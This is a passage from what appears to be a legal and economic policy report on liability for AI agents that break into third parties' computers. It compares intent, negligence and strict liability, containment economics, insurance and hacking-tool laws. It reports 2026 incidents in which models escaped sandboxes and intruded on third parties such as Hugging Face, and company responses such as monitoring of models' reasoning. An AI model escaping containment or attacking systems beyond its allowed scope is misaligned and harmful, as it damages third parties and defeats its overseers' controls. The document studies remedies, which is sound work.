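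The European Commission had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault easier to prove in ordinary civil suits, which companies can bring. The Future of Life Institute (2023) urged the EU to go further and adopt strict liability for general-purpose AI, with a fault-based rule and a reversed burden of proof for other high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, but the 2026 incidents have revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. One issue is harm during testing, before anyone sells a model.

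### Strict criminal offences

Legislators sometimes create crimes that require no guilty mind, mostly to protect public health and safety. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. He was fined $250 even though he had delegated the cleaning to others. Defendants in such cases can argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

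Courts resist extending strict liability to serious crimes. While hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan, a scrap dealer named Morissette picked up rusting bomb casings that he thought the government had abandoned, and he sold them for $84. Federal prosecutors charged him with converting government property, and the trial judge would not let the jury consider his belief. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that when Congress writes an old offence such as theft into a statute without mentioning intent, courts should assume that intent is still required.

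In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant owned a rifle that could fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun under federal law. He claimed not to know that it could. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew, partly because owning a gun is ordinary, lawful conduct for many Americans and partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison.

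Both rulings apply to hacking, because breaking into a computer resembles trespass and theft more than it resembles keeping a dirty warehouse, and running an AI agent is ordinary, lawful conduct. If Congress simply deleted the word "intentionally" from the CFAA, courts would probably read some mental-state requirement back in. Under either ruling, Congress could still state outright that an offence requires no intent, but a prison sentence for an engineer whose agent escaped a well-built sandbox would be very hard to defend.

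A fine on a company is more plausible. The state would collect the money, not the victim, but anyone harmed by a CFAA violation can sue, so a strict liability offence in that statute would give victims a civil claim. The offence would also criminalise a hired tester who checked an address carefully but still attacked the wrong one. Even a small fine could matter a great deal to a firm whose clients have to trust it with their networks.

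### Ohm's proposal and the SAFE AI Act

Congress could also write a new civil rule for AI agents without deciding whether they are products or dangerous activities. Roll Call reports that Ohm encouraged Congress at the September hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He thought civil courts could already hold companies to account under federal consumer protection law and state tort law, and he praised judge-made law as "flexible and adaptable".

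According to LaCasse's account of the same hearing, Ohm recommended strict liability only for serious physical injury or death. Victims would not have to argue about common usage, but the rule would exclude nearly everything agents are known to have done so far. If the hired tester's agent strayed into a hospital network and a patient died, the developer would be liable without proof of fault, but if the agent only copied the hospital's records, the hospital would have to rely on existing law.

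The SAFE AI Act would be broader. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a release that Targeted News Service carried. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This wording fits the Hugging Face attack well, since the attack was an unintended action against a third party.

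It is not clear from that description whether the rule is strict. Liability for unintended actions cannot depend on intent, but it could depend on carelessness, as the Hawley-Murphy bill's rule for developers does. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promotes safety rules, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and does not mention suits by victims. This evidence is not enough to count the bill as a strict liability proposal.

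Whether the draft imposes strict liability would depend on a few words. If it makes a developer liable whenever its model acts against a third party, the rule is strict, and even a careful laboratory must compensate the victim. If a developer can avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable precautions, the rule is effectively negligence, perhaps with an easier burden of proof for the victim.

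The hired tester example also raises the question of whose intent matters. Suppose the firm enters the wrong address, and the agent attacks it as instructed. The firm intended an attack, though not on that victim, and the developer had no particular attack in mind. Making the developer pay would be too lenient on the firm that made the mistake, unless the developer could recover the money from it.

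The draft has one Republican sponsor, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Jacobs describes it as a minimum that state law could exceed, so a state could still adopt its own strict liability rule.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made the best-known argument for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), before any of these attacks. He notes that developers gain from building advanced AI while other people bear much of the risk. He argues that negligence liability does not correct this because nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so a developer could follow the best current practice and still cause a disaster. Courts in negligence cases also tend to ask whether the defendant skipped a particular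 precaution, and rarely whether it should have built or released the system at all.

Weil would have courts treat training and deploying advanced AI with unpredictable abilities as abnormally dangerous. He recognizes that this is not enough for the worst cases, because a catastrophe could destroy the company or the courts that would make it pay. He would therefore allow punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that the system could have caused a harm too large to compensate. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement. He also proposes compulsory insurance.

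This theory fits the Hugging Face attack better than existing law does. The clean-up may have cost little for a company of OpenAI's size, but the same failure in a more capable model, or against a power company, could have been far worse. Under Weil's scheme, a court could make OpenAI pay damages for that risk. The amount would be hard to calculate, because a jury would have to put a figure on a disaster that did not happen, and two juries could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

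Critics often object that strict liability would discourage innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, and that it would lead laboratories to ask what would make their systems safe rather than which compliance steps would satisfy an attorney general. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on developers collecting most of the benefit they create. A tester who finds a flaw in widely used software protects millions of people who never pay for it. If testers bear the full cost of accidents but collect only part of the benefit, some useful tests will not happen.

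Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, raises a more serious objection. Society depends heavily on frontier developers to discover what is wrong with their own models, and the fear of tort suits gives them a reason not to investigate or disclose problems. He concludes that liability after the fact, as the only way to govern frontier AI, is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers look for risks and deal with them.

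Strict liability partly answers this, because the company owes damages whether or not it looked for the danger. But the victim still has to find out whom to sue. Some of Anthropic's victims learned of the break-ins only from Anthropic. Under a strict rule, Anthropic would have been telling them that it owed them money. Ramakrishnan is right that a liability rule also needs a duty to report, but the objection is a stronger reason not to rely on strict liability alone than to reject it.

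## How each rule changes the caution of those who run agents

The prospect of paying damages after an intrusion can change what a deployer does beforehand. The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of this effect in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He distinguished how much care people take each time, such as how fast they drive, from their activity level, meaning how often they do the risky thing, such as how many miles they drive.

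Under a negligence rule, drivers who take proper care owe nothing for the pedestrians they still occasionally hit. They have a strong reason to drive carefully but no reason to consider the remaining risk when they decide whether to drive, so some will take a drive on a whim. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident they cause. They drive just as carefully, but they skip trips that are worth less to them than the expected harm.

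### A worked example

Suppose an intrusion costs its victim $400,000. A run without containment has a 2% chance of causing one, so its expected harm is $8,000. Containment, such as a monitored sandbox with no route to the internet, costs $3,000 a run and lowers the chance to 0.5%, cutting expected harm to $2,000. Containment is worth buying because it prevents $6,000 of expected harm for $3,000. A contained run still costs society $5,000, including the remaining expected harm, so it is worth doing only if its value is greater than that.

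| Rule | Deployer's expected cost per run without containment | With containment | What the deployer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | $0 | $3,000 | Runs anything of any value, uncontained |
| Negligence | $8,000 | $3,000 | Contains, and runs anything worth over $3,000 |
| Strict liability | $8,000 | $5,000 | Contains, and runs anything worth over $5,000 |

Under an intent standard, the deployer owes nothing for an unintended intrusion, so containment is a pure expense. Under negligence, a court would call it careless to skip a $3,000 precaution that prevents $6,000 of harm, so the deployer buys containment and owes nothing if an agent escapes anyway. It will go ahead with a run worth $4,000, which earns it $1,000 after containment but costs outsiders $2,000 on average from the remaining escapes. Strict liability stops that run because the deployer would also have to pay the $2,000 and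 would expect to lose $1,000.

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives a short proof. Let x be the spending on care per run, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm, z the number of runs and b(z) their total benefit to the deployer. The social optimum maximizes b(z) − z(x + p(x)h). Under strict liability, the deployer's own profit equals that expression, so it chooses the best level of care and the best number of runs. Under negligence, the deployer still chooses the best level of care, x\*, but it keeps adding runs until one more is worth only x\*, when it should stop at x\* + p(x\*)h. In the example, x\* is $3,000 and p(x\*)h is $2,000.

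The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more when p(x\*)h, the expected harm per run, is larger, and for laboratory tests it may be tiny. Anthropic found six intrusions in 141,006 runs. At $400,000 of harm each, that is about $17 a run, too little to make a laboratory cancel a useful test. The two rules would lead to noticeably different numbers of tests only if an intrusion could do far more damage than any has so far. At the same odds, harm of $400 million per intrusion would come to about $17,000 a run.

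A strictly liable testing firm would add about $2,000 per run to its bill, as Shavell's taxi drivers raise their fares to cover accidents. Its activity level would then fall because clients would buy fewer tests.

This argument does not depend on how common an activity is. US courts usually reserve strict liability for uncommon activities, a restriction Shavell (2018) criticises in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Even if every office used agents, that would not reduce the $2,000 of harm that remains after careful containment.

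Under strict liability, a court does not have to judge how careful the deployer was. Some care is very hard to observe from outside, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, which is Shavell's example, or how hard a laboratory's on-call staff think about an alert at night. Courts can hardly include such care in a negligence standard, so a negligence rule does little to encourage it. A strictly liable company still benefits from taking it, because it reduces the damages the company can expect to pay.

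Victims can take precautions too, and neither rule gives both sides perfect incentives. In the 1980 paper, Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm gives both sides the right activity level, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is better when restraining the people who cause the risk matters more than restraining the victims. That is probably true of agents, since a company like Hugging Face can hardly stay off the internet, and the threat of human hackers already gives it reason to secure its systems.

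### A run that protects other people

Now suppose the independent researcher plans a run worth $3,500 to her, and the flaw she expects to find is worth another $2,500 to people who use the software. The run is worth $6,000 in total and costs society $5,000, so she should do it. Under strict liability, she would bear the full $5,000 to gain only $3,500, so she would not do the run.

Under negligence, the researcher goes ahead with containment and society gains $1,000. Under the more lenient intent standard, she also goes ahead, but without containment. The run then costs society $8,000, which is $2,000 more than the good it does.

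Negligence leads to the right result here partly by luck. It excuses her from paying for $2,000 of harm to strangers, which roughly offsets the $2,500 of benefit she gives them for free. If the run were worth $2,500 to her and $3,500 to others, she would not pay for containment, and negligence would stop the run too. A more direct solution is for the people who benefit to pay her. If the software's maker offered a reward of more than $1,500 for the flaw, she would do the original run even under strict liability.

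### Deployers who cannot pay

Damages deter only people who have assets to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. A firm with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

A deployer with $100,000 in assets has a 2% chance of losing everything if it runs an agent without containment, an expected cost of $2,000 a run. Containment would cost it $3,000 under negligence. Under strict liability, the expected cost would be $3,500, because the deployer would still have a 0.5% chance of losing the $100,000. It skips containment under either rule and does every run worth more than $2,000, though each uncontained run costs society $8,000.

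Negligence gives poorer deployers a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because taking care removes their liability altogether. In the example, a deployer starts to buy containment when its assets pass $150,000 under negligence, but only when they pass $200,000 under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) shows that this comparison can change when care costs money, because a victim cannot collect what the deployer has already spent on care. In the example, this correction only lowers the strict liability threshold from $200,000 to $199,000.

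The model assumes that the deployer cares only about average losses, which fits a shell company better than a person. The independent researcher's $100,000 may include her house, and a 2% chance of losing it all probably worries her more than a $2,000 bill would. Researchers do report dropping work for fear of legal trouble. Strict liability could therefore deter a reckless start-up too little and the researcher too much, even if both have the same assets.

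There is good evidence that the problem is real. In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, premiums depended on how risky the insurer thought the driller was. Boomhower used state records in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) and found that small firms' environmental record improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. This is what one would expect if bankruptcy had been protecting the small firms from the cost of their accidents.

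A large company can also shift its risks to a small one. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that US oil and gas wells with low revenue often pass to firms with low revenue, and that owners are less likely to plug wells that have changed hands. A laboratory facing strict liability might likewise give its most dangerous tests to a contractor with little money. But *Liability and Organizational Choice* (2002) found that the big oil companies carried more of their crude themselves after the Exxon Valdez disaster of 1989, though many people had expected them to hire out their shipping. A laboratory might similarly keep its tests in-house, partly because it would not want to hand over its most capable model.

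### Victims who never find out

Shavell's basic model also assumes that every victim knows who caused the harm and collects damages, which is often untrue of intrusions. Some of Anthropic's victims did not notice the intrusions. Hugging Face did, but it could not at first identify its attacker and has not sued OpenAI.

Suppose victims recover only a quarter of the time. An uncontained run then costs the deployer $2,000 in expected damages, the same as for the deployer with $100,000, so it skips containment. Containment is worthwhile only if victims recover more than 37.5% of the time under negligence, or more than half the time under strict liability. The 2026 cases are too few to estimate the actual recovery rate, but nothing in them suggests it is that high.

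Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, object that economists have treated injurers who cannot pay and injurers whom nobody catches as one problem, though the difference matters for the remedy. If victims recover a quarter of the time, a court could restore the incentive to take care by awarding four times the harm, or $1.6 million in the example. This would work against OpenAI but not against a deployer that could not pay even $400,000. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) lists both inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit among the factors that decide whether society should rely on liability or on safety rules set in advance.

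### Whether to own up

Companies often know about an intrusion before the victim does, so the victim's chance of compensation depends partly on whether the company tells them. Under strict liability, telling the victim costs the company $400,000. If the victim has a 40% chance of tracing the intrusion anyway, staying silent costs $160,000 on average, so a company that considered only money would say nothing.

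A negligence rule discourages disclosure less than strict liability does, at least for careful companies. A laboratory that contained its agents properly can report an escape without expecting to pay damages, as long as it trusts the court to agree that it was careful. A careless one has the same reason to hide an escape as it would under strict liability. Under an intent standard, admitting an unintended intrusion carries almost no legal risk, which may be part of why Anthropic and OpenAI published so much in the summer of 2026. They also had reputations to protect, and in OpenAI's case Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the police.

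A separate penalty for concealment could make it cheaper for a company to disclose an intrusion than to hide it. If the company would owe $400,000 after disclosing, and a hidden intrusion has a 40% chance of being discovered, disclosure is cheaper only if the company would owe more than $1 million in total when caught.

It is too early to tell whether lawsuits have made companies less willing to disclose intrusions. OpenAI added disclosures to its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* through July, August and September, while California was investigating the company. But the first suits came only at the end of September, and if a company has since decided not to disclose an intrusion, there would be no public trace of that decision.

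### When nobody knows the standard

In the simple model, everyone knows what counts as reasonable care, but no such standard exists yet for containing agents. This uncertainty brings the effects of negligence closer to those of strict liability. Suppose a deployer buys the $3,000 containment but thinks a jury would have an even chance of calling it inadequate after an escape. Its expected liability is $1,000 a run, so it does only runs worth more than $4,000, rather than all those worth more than $3,000.

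It can also produce wasteful caution. Suppose a second layer of containment costs $900 and cuts the chance of an intrusion from 0.5% to 0.4%. It prevents only $400 of expected harm, so it isn't worth its cost. But if the extra layer would certainly satisfy a jury, it saves the deployer $1,000 of expected liability, so the deployer buys it. A strictly liable deployer would save only $400 and would not buy it. Hospitals make much the same choice when they order needless scans to protect themselves from malpractice suits.

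Negligence would encourage less caution if juries usually excused deployers that had skipped containment, perhaps because jurors could not follow the technical evidence. Deployers could then save money by skipping it. Such mistakes should become rarer as courts decide cases or an agency writes a standard, so they are a stronger argument against negligence in 2026 than they will be in ten years.

### What studies of other liability rules have found

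No study has measured how liability affects people who run AI agents. The closest evidence comes from oil tankers, chemical releases, medical implants and stolen personal data.

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. The act increased what shipowners must pay for spills without proof of fault, up to a limit that does not apply to gross negligence. In *OPA 90’s impact at reducing oil spills*, Homan and Steiner (2008) modelled the number of spills in US waters from 1976 to 2004, allowing for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers, the price of oil and the share of tankers with double hulls. They estimated that the act's measures other than the double-hull requirement cut the yearly number of spills of more than 10,000 gallons by about 63%. There were five such spills in 2004,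 compared with the 26 predicted from the pattern before the act.

The fall is large, but only some of it can be due to liability. The same act also improved inspections, audits and emergency plans, and the study measures all of these together with liability as a single change beginning in 1991. Spills had already been falling before then, and the forecast of 26 extends a model built on 15 years of data to a date 14 years later. The study also cannot compare strict liability with negligence, because US law already made shipowners strictly liable for clean-up costs, with lower limits. Agents also differ from tankers in ways that make it harder for victims to sue. An oil slick is easy to see and usually has an obvious owner, whom the act required to carry insurance. Homan and Steiner's figure is best read as a generous upper limit.

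Austin and Alberini (2001), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, come closer to isolating the effect of the standard itself. They compared unintended pollution releases across US states and over time, as states adopted different liability rules in their hazardous waste laws. Strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of releases. This result appears only when their model allows for pollution influencing which rule a state adopts, so it depends on that adjustment being correct. They also suggest that small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in risky work, which is another example of the judgment-proof problem. Their study probably applies to agents better than the tanker study does, because a leak, like an intrusion, can go unnoticed for a long time.

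The best evidence that liability can deter useful work comes from medical implants. Around 1990 a small maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2022) used the sudden rise in liability risk for such suppliers as a natural experiment, comparing innovation in implants with innovation in technologies that the rise did not affect. Implant innovation fell substantially, but the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall significantly, so the downstream companies that needed the plastic bore the burden.

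A developer that rents out a model resembles the polymer supplier. Security researchers bring in a small part of its revenue, and if their accidents could cost it millions, it might refuse to serve them. This is a serious objection to strict liability for developers, but it depends on the developer being able to separate researchers from its other customers. It applies less to laboratories that test their own models, because they cannot sell an advanced model for long without knowing what it can do.

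*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026), a later study of leading device firms, found that lawsuits led both the defendants and other firms selling the same kind of device to introduce fewer new products. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and the firms' patenting did not slow. The deterrent effect may therefore be limited mostly to the kind of product that drew the suits. Neither study shows that patients were worse off, since some of the devices that were never introduced might have been dangerous.

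Evidence on disclosure comes from US state laws that make companies tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. By the end of 2009, 45 states had such a law. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared states before and after they adopted these laws and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They used victims' own complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, which gave 800 observations, one for each state in each half-year.

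Estimates of the fall have varied. A working version of the paper by Romanosky and colleagues put it at 5.7%, and Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reported an earlier estimate of only 2%, based on data to 2007. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls whether these laws work "far from settled". A small benefit seems likely, but legislators should not expect much from a reporting duty alone.

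Romanosky and colleagues also explain that they did not simply count breaches because a law that forces companies to report them can raise the recorded number even if fewer are happening. Any law that required companies to report intrusions by agents would have the same effect, and its critics would no doubt cite the increase as proof that it had failed. In other respects, the two kinds of law are less alike. A person who learns that a thief has her card number can cancel the card, and part of the benefit of breach disclosure laws may have come from that. A company that learns about an agent's intrusion can change its passwords, but the notice mainly helps it identify whom to sue.

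### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI did a good deal about unintended intrusions, although the worked example, taken literally, implies that companies do nothing about them under an intent standard. In August, Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that the company was strengthening safeguards for its most advanced models because of their growing ability to hack. OpenAI's technical report, published a week later, includes a plan to restrict network access across its research systems, test their security regularly and automatically, monitor the models' written reasoning and centralize incident response.

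In November OpenAI said it monitored its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use involving tools. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Monitoring is extra care, but a pause lowers the activity level, and neither an intent standard nor a negligence rule gives a company much reason to lower it.

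Other pressures can explain this. The agents had damaged OpenAI's own systems, so containment protected the company as well as strangers. OpenAI also faced an investigation in California, proposals in Congress and customers who might reasonably worry about their data. Some of those pressures come from the law or the fear of a stricter one, so the episode does not prove that liability is unnecessary. The changes also came after the damage. If a rule had made OpenAI expect to pay, someone might have taken the June alert more seriously, though nobody can know that.

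When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, its prospectus warned that agents could expose it to large claims if they caused harm while acting for users, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The prospectus also said it was unclear who would be responsible or whether Anthropic's contracts would protect it. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, including the risk that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

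This is weak evidence about caution, because companies tend to list any risk their lawyers can think of. Investors can sue over omissions. It does suggest that Anthropic's lawyers did not regard the intent requirement in hacking law as a complete defence, and such uncertainty can influence a company before any court has ruled.

Insurers have been more cautious than the developers. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. General liability policies mostly cover injury and damage to physical property, so they would rarely have paid for an intrusion. Exclusions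 in the professional liability policies that testing firms buy would matter much more.

Whether insurance makes deployers more careful depends on what the insurer can observe (Shavell 1986). An insurer that can check for containment will charge about $2,000 a run with containment and $8,000 without it, so the deployer will contain the agent. Insurers can verify fairly easily that a sandbox has no internet connection, but not that staff read their alerts, so a fully insured deployer might stop paying attention to alerts.

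Poorer deployers have little reason to buy insurance. For the deployer with $100,000, three quarters of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. A law could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can shut out people with few assets whose work is worth doing. If insurers also exclude AI from their policies, a small testing firm could not buy the required insurance.

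## What laws against hacking tools did to defenders

Damages and insurance influence people who run agents, but many countries also punish people who make or share software that others could use to break into computers, even if nobody has broken in. Security workers have lived with such laws for about 25 years, and their reactions are evidence of what happens when the law tries to separate good uses of a dangerous program from bad ones.

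A dual-use tool is software that both attackers and defenders use. The usual example is Nmap, a free program that finds which services on a computer respond to network messages. An administrator runs it to find a service that someone forgot to switch off, and an intruder runs it to find a way in. Both run the same program, so the law needs another way to tell the administrator from the intruder.

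Liability under a design test depends on what the tool is for. Under an intent test, it depends on what the tool's maker or holder wants to do with it, and under a belief test, on what the supplier thinks other people will do with it. Suppose a researcher publishes a password-stealing program to embarrass a careless manufacturer, and expects criminals to copy it. She would be safe under an intent test but probably not under a belief test, and the outcome of a design test would depend on how a court described the program.

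| Law | What the tool must be | What the person must think |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, article 6 | Primarily designed or adapted for computer crime | Wants someone to use it for such a crime |
| Germany, section 202c | A program whose purpose is computer crime | Plans such a crime, or expects one and accepts it |
| UK, section 3A(2) | Anything, including any program or data | Believes it is likely to be used for a computer crime |
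| US, section 1201 | Primarily designed to bypass a copyright lock, of little other commercial use, or marketed for bypassing | Nothing in a civil suit; wilfulness and a profit motive in a criminal case |

### The Budapest compromise

The Budapest Convention had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Article 6 requires them to criminalise making, selling, obtaining or distributing hacking tools, though they may opt out of most of it. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* likens this approach to a 1929 treaty on counterfeit money. The drafters feared a black market in hacking tools and wanted to stop it before it led to break-ins.

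The drafters argued at length about dual-use tools. Covering only tools designed exclusively for crime would have made the offence almost impossible to prove. Covering every tool would have made the owner's intent the only difference between a criminal and an administrator. They settled on tools designed or adapted "primarily" for crime, which they expected would usually exclude dual-use ones. A prosecutor must also prove direct intent, meaning the defendant wanted someone to use the tool to commit a computer crime.

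Article 6 also excludes tools for the authorized testing or protection of a computer system. That exception suits hired testers, whose clients have agreed to the attack, but independent researchers have nobody's permission and so have to rely on their lack of criminal intent.

### Germany's section 202c

Germany implemented article 6 through section 202c of its criminal code, in force since 11 August 2007. The section makes it punishable by up to a year in prison to prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit such a crime. A separate clause covers passwords.

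German legislators knew about the risk to defenders, according to the Constitutional Court's decision *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked whether the draft protected people who use hacking tools to check their own systems. The government replied that the draft did not cover dual-use tools, and a parliamentary committee agreed that a tool was not covered merely because it could be used for crime. Parliament then passed the text unchanged, so the reassurance was in committee papers that few programmers would read.

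Many defenders took down their work in response to Germany's anti-hacker law. Stefan Esser, an expert on the web programming language PHP, removed the exploit code he had published to prove that PHP's flaws were real, according to SecurityFocus' *German anti-hacker law* (2007). Dark Reading's *Hacking Germany's New Computer Crime Law* reports that Thierry Zoller, an engineer at the security firm n.runs, withdrew a Bluetooth hacking tool. The research group Phenoelit gave its list of default passwords for network products to an operator abroad. The makers of KisMAC, a program for detecting wireless networks, closed the project, according to Make's *The Hacker Tool Law in Effect*.

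Nobody counted the withdrawals, and some may have been partly in protest. Rasch (2009), in *German hacker-tool law snares...no-one*, wrote that numerous security companies had announced they would leave Germany, though this does not prove that they did. He also found that prosecutors had brought no cases under the section in nearly two years. Attackers could still download the same tools from other countries, so the law had probably hurt defenders more than it hurt criminals.

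### What the Constitutional Court decided

Three people challenged section 202c. One managed a company that broke into clients' networks at their request, sometimes with malicious software from anonymous hacker forums. Another taught computer science in Berlin and gave his students security tools, including nmap, knowing that a few had misused them. The third was a Linux user who feared that merely installing nmap was a crime.

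In May 2009 the court refused to hear the complaints because the law did not apply to what any of the three had described. It distinguished what a program is made for from what it can be used for. Section 202c covers a program only if someone developed or modified it to commit a crime and that aim is outwardly visible, for example in the program's design or in how its maker advertises it. Nmap is useful to intruders, but nothing about it shows that its developers wrote it for them.

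The testing company's malicious software could meet the design test, since its origin suggested a criminal purpose. The company was still not liable because it used the software only on consenting clients. The court advised the company to keep good records of each client's permission.

The decision gives less protection to people who publish hacking tools. The court followed the prevailing scholarly view that conditional intent is enough. Under this German standard, which is weaker than the direct intent in the Budapest Convention, a person expects that a crime may follow and accepts it. The court thought that posting malicious software freely online, where the poster cannot tell who will download it, would readily suggest conditional intent. Esser's exploits would probably have survived the design test, but a researcher who republishes a criminal's program as a warning could still be liable.

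Defenders still worried after the ruling. In September 2009, the blog post *repercussions of bad german laws on security research* (2009) described an attempt to download one of Esser's exploits that led only to a notice. The notice said such code was now illegal "because someone COULD use them to commit crimes", a reading the court had rejected four months earlier. More than three years later, an amendment before a Bundestag inquiry (2013) still referred to uncertainty at security firms and universities, and recommended reviewing the hacking offences. Some of that caution was reasonable, because a refusal to hear a complaint does not formally bind other courts.

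### The UK's section 3A

Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act in 2006. According to *Computer misuse offences*, it is a crime to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" in a computer offence, with a maximum sentence of two years. A supplier can be guilty without wanting anyone to commit a crime, even if the program is entirely legitimate.

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "likely", which the act does not define. Suppose 10,000 people download a free scanner and each has a one in 1,000 chance of using it for a crime. Its author should expect about ten crimes, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. If "likely" applies to the tool as a whole, anyone who publishes a popular scanner and understands these odds is guilty. If it applies to each copy, the 0.1% chance is far too low to count as likely.

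According to Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008), the UK government issued guidelines on its hacking tool ban after the security industry lobbied it. The current version, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, tells prosecutors that mere suspicion is not enough. They should consider how much thought the supplier gave to who would use the program, such as whether it went to a vetted list of security professionals or onto the open internet. They should also consider whether its developer made it solely for crime, whether it is on sale through legitimate channels, whether many people use it legitimately and how many have installed it.

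These factors protect established products well but help independent researchers less, because a new tool has no customers or installed base. The CyberUp campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) argued that only a change in the law could reassure researchers. Guidance can also change without a vote in Parliament.

The guidance gives little reason to think that prosecutors pursue defenders. Its only sentencing example involving section 3A is the case of Lewys Martin, who attacked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and the Kent police. But a few reported convictions cannot show how many people decided not to publish.

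### Copyright locks in the United States

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects the locks that publishers put on digital works. It prohibits bypassing a lock that controls access to a work, and trafficking in tools primarily designed for bypassing. A copyright owner who sues does not have to prove that the defendant wanted anyone to infringe.

In 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to defeat its new watermarks, hidden signals meant to control the copying of songs. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues succeeded and planned to present a paper in April 2001. The Recording Industry Association of America warned them by letter that they could face action under the DMCA, and they withdrew the paper. Felten then sued to establish his right to publish, the association said it had never meant to sue him, and the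 team presented the paper that August. A federal judge dismissed the case because there was no longer a dispute, so it produced no ruling that would protect other researchers.

In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had just given a talk at a hacker conference in Las Vegas. He had helped his employer, ElcomSoft, write a program that removed the restrictions on Adobe's e-books. A buyer could use it to back up a book or to pirate one. Adobe had complained to the authorities but soon withdrew its support for the prosecution. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in custody, and prosecutors later agreed to drop the charges against him in return for his testimony.

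A criminal conviction under the DMCA requires wilfulness, so the judge at ElcomSoft's trial told the jurors that they had to find that the company knew its conduct was illegal and intended to break the law. They acquitted it in December 2002. The foreman said afterwards that the jurors thought the product was illegal but did not believe ElcomSoft had meant to break the law. The intent requirement therefore decided the case, but only after an arrest and 17 months of uncertainty.

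Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, had no such protection in a civil suit. He had posted a program that unlocked DVDs, along with links to other copies of it. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order forbidding both. Corley said he was reporting the news, but his motive did not matter once the court had decided what the program was designed to do.

From the start, the DMCA had narrow exceptions for encryption research and authorized security testing. In 2005 Alex Halderman, a graduate student working with Felten, found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG music CDs made customers' computers less secure. He delayed publishing for several weeks while he consulted lawyers, and customers kept playing the discs during that time.

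In 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions every three years, allowed good-faith security research on certain devices. Later decisions renewed and widened the exemption, but it covers only the act of bypassing a lock. A researcher may break the lock on her own device to study it, but if she gives a colleague the tool she used, she needs another defence.

### Marcus Hutchins

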